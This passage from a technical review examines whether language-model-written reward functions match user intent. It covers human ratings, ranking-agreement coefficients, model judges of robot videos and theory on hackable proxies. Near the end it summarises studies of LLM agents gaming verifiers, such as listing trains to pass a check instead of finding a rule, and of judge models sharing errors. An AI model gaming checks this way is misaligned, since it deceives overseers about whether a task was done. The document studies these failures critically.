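| Hopper | 3.41 | 4.92 | 4.83 |
| Lunar Lander | 3.83 | 4.92 | 4.93 |
| Swimmer | 4.19 | 4.14 | 3.41 |
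| Highway | 4.44 | 4.06 | 3.91 |

Each number is the average rating of the best of the ten videos for that environment and kind of prompt. These high ratings are compatible with the low mean. For example, if one video scored 4.93 and the other nine averaged 1.83, the mean of all ten would be 2.14.

The table is the relevant result for a user who trains ten agents, watches all ten videos and picks the best. The mean is a better guide for someone who trains one agent and uses it. An automatic search falls between these cases, because it would choose by success rate and might not choose the agent whose video people rated highest.

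Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues conclude from the table that image prompts produced better-aligned behaviour on Swimmer and Highway. The best image video beat the best text video by 0.05 on Swimmer and 0.38 on Highway. With about 15 ratings per video, the standard errors of these differences are roughly 0.3 and 0.4, so both could easily be chance. Text beat images by more than a point on Hopper and Lunar Lander.

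### The claim of improved alignment

In the abstract, Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues claim that VIRAL speeds up learning "while ensuring improved alignment with user intent", but the human study has no baseline for measuring that improvement. The annotators didn't rate agents trained on the standard rewards or compare agents before and after refinement. The test of video feedback compared two versions, but it measured landings, not whether people thought the craft had followed its instructions.

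The standard reward would sometimes be too weak a baseline. In the earlier version of the paper, Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues describe a lander that learned to hover from an annotated image and the prompt "Do not crash but do not land; I want to make a stationary flight." Lunar Lander's standard reward gives 100 points for coming to rest, so it would be a poor way to teach hovering. The example shows that VIRAL can produce a behaviour the standard reward wasn't designed for, but not how often this works or whether VIRAL does it better than Eureka or a programmer given the same prompt.

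The evidence supports the narrower claim that VIRAL can raise success rates on simple tasks and that, in ten attempts, it often produces at least one that people think follows the instruction.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

Human ratings of this kind come after training, when a mistake has already used up computing time. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that doesn't require training on the new reward. A person ranks some recorded trajectories, the reward function ranks the same trajectories by their return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

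σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number in opposite order. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if they are exactly reversed. Without ties, the formula reduces to the simpler one from the Gran Turismo study.

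Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A policy that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes once has an expected return of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

The reward therefore ranks this risky policy above staying parked, but most people would prefer the car to stay parked. Four options make six pairs, and the reward orders five of them correctly, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

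A crash penalty of −90 creates a tie, because the risky policy then has an expected return of 0, the same as staying parked. In this case P is 5, Q is 0 and X₀ is 1, so σ = 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. With any larger penalty, every pair is in the same order under the reward as in the person's ranking, and σ is 1.

The coefficient gives every pair the same weight. In this example, the only wrong pair is the one that would lead the car to take a one-in-ten chance of crashing, so 0.67 doesn't mean the car is mostly safe.

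Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change σ. In tasks that go on forever, adding potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. This follows from the cancellation that Ng and colleagues used. If the runs end and the final potential varies, as in Lunar Lander's own reward, the ranking can change.

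The choice of trajectories matters too. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied trajectories, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. Like CARD's check on stored trajectories, the coefficient can't reveal a loophole that no trajectory exploits.

In a small grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories were highly correlated with coefficients from 1,200. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, not far from the roughly 100 choices needed in Gran Turismo. Ma and colleagues tested the coefficient in Gran Turismo against 400 choices, and they point out that no theory guarantees that a reward with a higher σ will produce an agent people prefer.

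### Whether the coefficient helps people

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had studied or worked on reinforcement learning. The task was a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid world that Singh and colleagues used. In each round, participants chose between two reward functions, aiming to match an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they had only the code and the ranking, and 93 per cent of the time when they also had the coefficient. Adding a chart of the rankings brought this to 95 per cent. Participants also reported a lower mental workload with the coefficient.

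However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score rather than from a person. That score was the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry, and the researchers also used it to decide which reward was better. The study shows that people find it hard to predict an agent's behaviour from reward code and that the coefficient helps them, but it doesn't test whether the coefficient captures a real person's wishes.

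A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real judgements. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of Lunar Lander clips and chose the better clip in each, giving priority to landing on the pad. Eleven other practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match these choices. All could compare the two returns in every pair, but only six also received the coefficient.

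Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched the pad with at least one leg in 63 per cent of landings, compared with 20 per cent for the five people without the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points. The second group's figures would result if one person's reward worked every time and the other four never worked, so a single different participant could have changed that group's average a lot.

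This experiment comes closer to a user's intention because the preferences came from a person. But the final measure was again a success rate, which can include landings on the pad that the researcher would have disliked.

Tuning by hand was slow, with an average of 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without. So Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of σ:

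E[y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))]

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. When α is large, each pair contributes close to 1 or −1, much like the original count. Each pair can lower the average by only a limited amount, so a few mistaken labels do less damage than in the usual method, where the penalty for a confident error has no limit. In Gran Turismo, this led to more distinct driving styles than the usual method. But once a reward model has trained on a set of choices, a high σ on them is no longer independent evidence that the model is right, so the check needs new choices.

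### How well models judge robot videos

Human ratings are slow to collect, so *Reward Design Agent* used a model as its judge. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. (This is not the Lee who led *Reward Design Agent*.) Each model received an instruction and a video, and scored the final result from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. A score of 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement.

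Most of the available recordings showed robots succeeding. To create failures, the researchers had language models write new instructions for the same videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. The researchers also cut some successful videos short. A person checked every label in the test set, and the researchers discarded those that didn't pass. The test set also includes 1,000 recordings from RoboArena, a collection of natural successes and failures that people had scored.

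The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the label:

MAE = (1/N) Σᵢ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

If the five labels were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | All recordings | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
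| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 1.830 |

An error near 0.8 is too large for a judge that has to tell a finished task from one with a small fault, since their scores are only one point apart. The error for GPT-5, which Reward Design Agent uses for its diagnoses, was 0.283 on one set of robot recordings and 1.366 on another, so a good average doesn't guarantee good judgement on a new robot.

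The researchers made RoboReward 8B by training Qwen3-VL 8B on 45,072 scored recordings. Much of the training data came from the same process as the test labels, which probably helped the model on the test. Training reduced the error by 0.227 overall, but by only 0.079 on RoboArena, where people supplied the scores.

Two judges with the same average error can also differ in how well they rank policies. A judge that always scores one point too high can still put nearly every pair of policies in the right order, but one that is sometimes a point too high and sometimes a point too low can get many pairs wrong.

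Lee and colleagues then checked whether the judge's accuracy matters when it supplies the reward. In simulation, more accurate judges led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real robot arm, they trained policies for two tasks and tested each policy 20 times. For moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the success rate rose from 5 per cent to 75 with rewards from a person, 50 with RoboReward 8B and 10 with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. For opening a drawer, it rose from 10 per cent to 90, 80 and 45 respectively. With 20 trials per policy, the difference between 75 and 50 per cent could be chance, but the difference between 50 and 10 is less likely to be.

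Both tasks have a clear end state, so the results are weaker evidence of whether a model can judge how a robot did something, such as whether it pushed a box gently.

More recent evidence suggests the same division. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) mainly tests models that generate robot videos, but it also compares automatic judges with people. GPT-5.4 agreed with people relatively well on whether a task was complete and whether the behaviour was risky, but the paper concludes that models can't yet replace human judges, especially for fine visual detail and consistency over time. A judge trained for one kind of video can do much better. In *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), such a judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.89, though on only 50 videos.

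Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because it can't reveal errors the models share. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three open models rate the same robot videos and chose the two that agreed most as its judges, although even these agreed only moderately.

### How often people agree

People's judgements aren't a perfect standard either. In *RoboWorM* (2026), two raters assessed the physics in generated robot videos and gave exactly the same answer in 53.6 per cent of 8,093 cases. A model that matched one rater 55 per cent of the time would agree with that rater about as often as the other rater did.

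A common way to allow for lucky matches is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two people independently annotated each of 914 robot clips. On whether a clip contained a failure, κ was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds. If chance agreement were 50 per cent, the annotators would have agreed on about 88 per cent of the short clips and 81 per cent of the long ones. Annotators agreed less about how serious a failure was. Long tasks are therefore harder to judge for people as well as models, and splitting a long video into short clips may make the ratings more reliable.

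Both studies used model-generated videos of robots. These videos can contain visual faults that a simulator wouldn't produce, so the exact figures may not carry over to recordings of trained agents.

A small sample of human ratings can make a model's ratings more useful. Suppose that a model approves 95 per cent of runs that follow the instruction and wrongly approves 20 per cent of those that don't. If a share t of the runs truly follow it, the share that the model approves is

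m = 0.95t + 0.20(1 − t)

A policy that follows the instruction in 30 per cent of runs gets a rating of 42.5 per cent, and one that follows it in 70 per cent gets 72.5. The model's ratings overstate the worse policy's success and shrink the gap between the two from 40 points to 30. If people check enough runs to estimate the model's two error rates, researchers can calculate the true share, t, from the model's rating, m, as t = (m − 0.20)/0.75.

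The correction works only if the error rates are the same for every system in the comparison, and they may not be. If one system revises its rewards using a model's criticism, its agents may learn behaviour that similar models tend to wrongly approve. This is a reason to use a judge that played no part in writing or selecting the reward.

### Who judged the behaviour

The table lists the main studies of whether behaviour or rewards match people's judgements. As far as the papers report, none had the person who set the goal compare the final behaviour with an alternative without knowing which was which. That would be the most direct test of whether an agent does what its user wanted.

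| Study | Who judged | How many judgements | Baseline | Independent of the reward's author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIRAL, Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues | 25 annotators | 1,777 ratings of 120 videos | None, only other kinds of prompt | Apparently; the paper doesn't say how it recruited them |
| Eureka with human comments | 20 people | 20 votes on one pair of videos | Eureka's automatic choice | Yes |
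| REvolve | 10 people per generation, then a new group | 1,400 planned during the search, plus the final comparison | Eureka, an expert's reward and a human driver | Yes, in the final comparison |
| ICPL's jumping humanoid | 20 people | 20 votes on one pair of videos | The best jump from unguided code | Yes |
| Reward Design Agent, Lee and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 60 ratings per task for each method | Eureka and human-written rewards | Partly; GPT-5 wrote the rewards, and OpenAI made both models |
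| Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues | 10 people who knew the game | Roughly 200 to 300 choices | GPT-4.1's choices on the same pairs | Yes |
| Choosing rewards, Muslimani and colleagues | The task's own score | A ranking of 12 trajectories | The same choices without the coefficient | Yes, but not a person |
| Tuning Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues | One of the researchers | 148 choices | Tuning without the coefficient | Yes; the participants set the weights |

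## What automated reward writing does to specification risk

Engineers also get reward functions wrong when they write them by hand, so the fair test of automation is whether it makes a wrong specification more or less likely.

The user's intention passes through more steps when reward writing is automated. The table compares each step with what happens when an engineer writes the reward and watches the agent.

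| Step | What automation changes | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to goal prompt | The user has to put the goal into words or pictures | Adds a source of error for programmers, who could have gone straight to code; for others, replaces explaining the goal to an engineer |
| Goal prompt to the model's reading | The model fills in steps and numbers the user left out | Removes some omissions and adds wrong guesses |
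| Reading to reward code | The model chooses the terms and weights | Leaves many of the mistakes that people make |
| Reward code to policies | Agents train on dozens of candidates instead of a few | Adds chances to find a loophole |
| Policies to final choice | A score or a judging model often replaces the engineer's eye | Moves errors from the reward to the score |

A later step in this chain can correct an earlier error or undo earlier correct work, so errors don't simply add up. A search can succeed despite a wrong description if the fitness score is correct, as Eureka's two door tasks suggest. But a score that accepts any landing can make the search discard reward functions that followed the user's drawn path. If a user has time to check only one thing, the fitness score is the best choice.

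An engineer told to make an agent "land gently" can ask how gently, but Eureka and VIRAL write the reward code without asking, so the ambiguity remains at least until someone sees the trained agent.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make the true result worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

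J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under one of them doesn't count as a disagreement.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that leaves out only one room, such as the kitchen, is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's ranking.

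This changes if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Suppose one policy cleans the attic in 60 per cent of runs and never cleans another room, while a second cleans the attic in half of its runs and the kitchen in all of them. The proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom ranks the first policy higher, at 0.6 to 0.5, although its true value is lower, at 0.6 to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues considered the full set of stochastic policies, which choose each action with some probability. They proved that if the true reward distinguishes between policies at all, only two kinds of proxy reward are unhackable. One ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, and potential-based shaping produces proxies of this kind. The other gives every policy the same return, so it is useless for training.

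The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. If two rewards weight these visits differently, some trade-off will raise one return and lower the other. For example, suppose a user values closeness to the pad and gentleness equally, but the proxy gives gentleness a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. A policy that gains 1 unit of closeness and loses 1.05 units of gentleness has a true return 0.05 lower and a proxy return 0.055 higher. Ignoring policies that score badly on the proxy doesn't help, and neither does considering only policies that are nearly deterministic, because the same trade-offs exist within those sets.

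A language model that chooses reward weights based on one sentence has almost no chance of reproducing the user's ranking exactly. Its reward function will therefore almost always be hackable in this sense, but so will a human engineer's.

The theory is more favorable for the fitness score, which only has to choose among policies that training has already produced, at most 80 in a Eureka search. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, a useful, unhackable proxy exists even if it doesn't copy the true ranking. A success function that treats several good landings as equal could be such a proxy. But nobody knows which policies the search will produce, so a user can't confirm beforehand that a particular score is safe.

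*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies' visit counts always lie on one line, and a proxy that prefers one of the two policies either agrees with the true reward's ranking or reverses it. Guarantees for small sets of policies can be very narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one for the repaired reward and a reference policy.

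An agent won't necessarily hack a hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" because it includes tiny disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. It also includes behaviour that is good for the user but scores badly on the proxy, which training is unlikely to find. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment, and this advice also suits generated reward code.

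A correct reward can still rank policies wrongly if the simulator's physics are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this problem the same way as reward hacking, but with two models of the environment instead of two rewards. For environment models, a finite set of policies isn't enough to guarantee that a harmless approximation exists. The problem matters for automated reward writing because the search relies on simulated training. DrEureka's tests showed that a reward can work with one set of physics settings and fail with another.

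### Proxies that track the goal only under ordinary behaviour

If almost every proxy is hackable, a user needs to know how far training can go before the proxy fails. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers usually choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and rewarding something that correlates with success there.

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute. Average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so cars already on the motorway moved freely while those behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

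Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions of a chosen base policy, such as normal driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true return than the base policy. The table shows true returns in four of their environments. Each value is the median of five training runs, and higher is better.

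| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for leaving base behaviour | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

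In every case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone gave worse results than not training at all. These environments don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose them as examples of it.

The penalty in the fourth column comes from a theorem. Let P be the policy's improvement over the base policy on the proxy and T its improvement on the true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

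T ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here χ² measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions, and it is 0 if they behave identically. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy has improved by 1. If χ² is 2, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.43. If χ² is 10, the lower bound is −0.42, so the true reward may have fallen.

The penalty would be harder to apply than the table implies, because the table reports scores for the best of several penalty strengths, and a user who can't measure the true reward can't pick the strength that way. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r, which the user doesn't know either.

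A language model that writes rewards knows a lot about how tasks normally go, which should help it choose proxies with a high r, but that knowledge doesn't keep χ² small. Eureka trains every policy from scratch, so it has no trusted policy to stay near. The bound also requires the new policy to avoid any combination of state and action that the base policy never visits, so it can't cover a wholly new behaviour such as racing in reverse. It is more useful for a robot that already has a working controller.

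### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent normally treats its reward function as the definition of its goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agent instead treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later meets lava, which she forgot to penalise, and may drive through it if it follows the reward literally.

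Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ stands for the written weights, w* for the true weights and M̃ for the training environment, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

φ(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory ξ, such as time spent on grass, and the expectation covers the trajectories that a robot following w̃ would choose in M̃. A larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible w*.

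Suppose two versions of w* differ only in the weight on lava, which is 0 in one and −10 in the other. No training trajectory touches lava, so w* · φ(ξ) is the same for both, and the formula gives them the same probability. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about which weight is right. The robot draws a sample of plausible weights and chooses the path whose worst-case reward across the sample is highest, which leads it around the lava.

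This worked in a small grid world, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for a target. Because the robot is cautious about anything unfamiliar, it also avoids good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

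The method's central assumption must be applied carefully when a model writes the reward. A function wins a Eureka search by leading to a high fitness score in the training environment, so it is evidence about the fitness score and only indirectly about what the user wants. If the score doesn't measure whether water leaves the kettle, the winning function can't provide evidence that the user cares about it.

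Automation does make one part of the idea easy to try. A search produces many reward functions from the same prompt, and a user can compare them on a situation that training didn't include. If several functions all train a lander to land on level ground but score a landing on a slope differently, the prompt probably didn't determine how to score that landing. Similar scores are less informative, because the functions come from one language model and may all leave out the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of designers that doesn't allow for such systematic mistakes.

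### How well people design rewards

Human reward design is messier than published expert rewards make it look. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, spend an hour on a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid world. As before, the true score was the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

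With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted reward functions had the right optimal policy, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. So 53 per cent of the participants failed to specify a very simple task correctly, even though they knew the true score.

One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
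| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

With these rewards, the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat, because the agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water. The numbers still look reasonable as a ranking of how good each state is. Most participants (83 per cent) judged states one at a time like this, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. Another participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that state.

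Language models make the same mistake when their code floods an agent with small bonuses. They may have picked it up from human code.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function can be overfitted, meaning that it works with one learning algorithm or setting and fails with others. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, using discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The functions' rankings under the two discount factors had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each score averaged only ten agents. But when they retested one function with 1,000 agents, the true score accumulated over training was far higher at a discount factor of 0.8 (about 87,000 to 102,000) than at 0.99 (about 5,000 to 20,000).

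The participants overfitted too. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had already tried a function that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose criterion for overfitting, since one better result with any of the three is enough to meet it.

The same concern applies to automated search, perhaps more strongly. Booth's participants tried about four reward functions each, while a Eureka search can try 80 with a single algorithm and fixed settings. Anyone who reuses the winning code with a different algorithm or discount factor should test it again.

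Rewards in published research have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers on self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They applied eight checks, the first three for unsafe shaping, rankings of trips that most people would reject, and a tolerance of risk that people wouldn't accept. Most of the reward functions failed the tests in these three checks, and on some tests all of them failed.

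Thirteen of the papers used reward functions that rewarded a style of driving as well as its results, and two more were borderline. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Others rewarded driving near the centre of the lane or steering straight. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as reward shaping is partly subjective.

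Neither study tested language models, so they can't show that a model would do better, only that it wouldn't have to be especially good to match common practice. The checks also work on generated code. For example, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate how likely a crash must be before the reward favours staying parked.

### Reasons to expect less risk

Readable code is one argument for automating reward writing, but it is an advantage only over rewards such as neural networks and CLIP scores, since human-written rewards are also code. Even when they could read the code, participants in Muslimani and colleagues' first study often couldn't tell which reward function would train better agents. Readable code helps most when someone already suspects a particular fault, such as a reversed sign, and knows where to look.

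There is better evidence that automated reward writing makes revision easier. Text2Reward, for example, solved a cube-stacking task after two rounds of comments. An engineer could make similar changes by hand, but most users couldn't. But this benefit depends on someone saying what went wrong. In Gran Turismo, a model's neutral descriptions were a poor substitute for a researcher's comments.

Language models can also draw on broad knowledge of what people usually mean to fill in details that a hurried engineer might have left out. They can add a step the user didn't mention, such as reaching for a drawer's handle, or turn a general request for safety into specific reward terms, as GPT-4 did for DrEureka.

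This knowledge helps least when the user wants something unusual, because the model will tend to guess the usual meaning. It can also fail on ordinary requests, as when the simulated ant lay down the wrong way up. VIRAL's low average rating for following instructions also suggests that a plausible reading of a goal often doesn't produce the right behaviour, though the rating may cover only image prompts.

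### Reasons to expect more risk

An automated system searches through many more candidates for ones that score well on each proxy. As the best-of-16 calculation showed, selecting from more candidates raises the expected error along with the expected quality. A short trial can also make a reward function look safer than it is. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

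Reward Design Agent's package task supports part of this argument. A search guided by success alone could have stopped at a policy that ignored much of the instruction, but further search with a score that covered every subtask improved the behaviour. The harm from extra search therefore depends on how much of the instruction the score covers.

People may also pay less attention to each reward function. An engineer who writes one by hand watches it fail several times and learns how it works, while a Eureka user can run the whole search without watching any agent. To avoid this, the user only has to inspect the winner. In the Gran Turismo work, a researcher watched just one agent per round.

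The number of reward functions may matter more than the attention each one gets. Suppose an engineering team writes 10 reward functions a year and 2 are faulty. If automation lets the team produce 200 and only 5 per cent are faulty, each function is less likely to be faulty, but the team has 10 faulty ones to find instead of 2.

Language model agents can be very good at finding gaps in a success check. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule to explain which ones travel east, such as "trains with a red car". A program checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one. The researchers detected this shortcut by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, which breaks a list but not a real rule. GPT-5-mini took the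 shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high effort. When the researchers trained two identical models with different checking programs, a growing gap between the results of the two checks appeared only in the model trained with the weaker program. Their evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, but Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found models scoring well on a visible reward and badly on a hidden measure of the intended behaviour in several small grid worlds. In a boat race, telling one model that the goal was to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45. The remaining gap may partly reflect poor navigation.

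### When the writer and the judge make the same mistake

A second model can catch the first one's errors only if it doesn't share them. Suppose that the model that writes the reward misreads 20 per cent of prompts, and so does the model that judges the result. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both misread the same prompt is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

If the model that writes the reward and the model that judges the result each misread 20 per cent of prompts, they will both misread the same prompt 4 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, and 12 per cent if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. If both misread the prompt in the same way, the judge will approve the wrong behaviour, and a user who sees only the high score will have no warning.

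In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that an agent trained on an AI judge's scores inherits the judge's blind spots. They also hypothesise that repeated rounds of training and judging can stabilise shared errors instead of removing them. The hypothesis fits a system such as MoVLR, in which Gemini is both critic and judge.

Reward Design Agent shows how such an error could go undetected, because GPT-5's diagnosis relied on a "contact" score that didn't measure contact. Using a separate judge doesn't guarantee that the error will be caught either, as GPT-4.1's top ratings for the basketball policies showed. Without human ratings of the same videos, nobody can tell how often the two models made the same mistake.

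Models also write some of the graders. The voting programs in R∗ can filter out occasional errors, but if the model wrote them all from the same wrong interpretation of the task, they may all agree on the wrong answer.

Venuto and colleagues' verifier avoids much of this problem because it runs each generated check on recorded behaviour instead of asking another model to judge it. A second model might have approved GPT-4's faulty check for collecting the key, but running the check on random trajectories exposed the fault. Measurements such as the amount of water in the bucket can also expose faults, as long as the model that wrote the reward didn't also choose what to measure.
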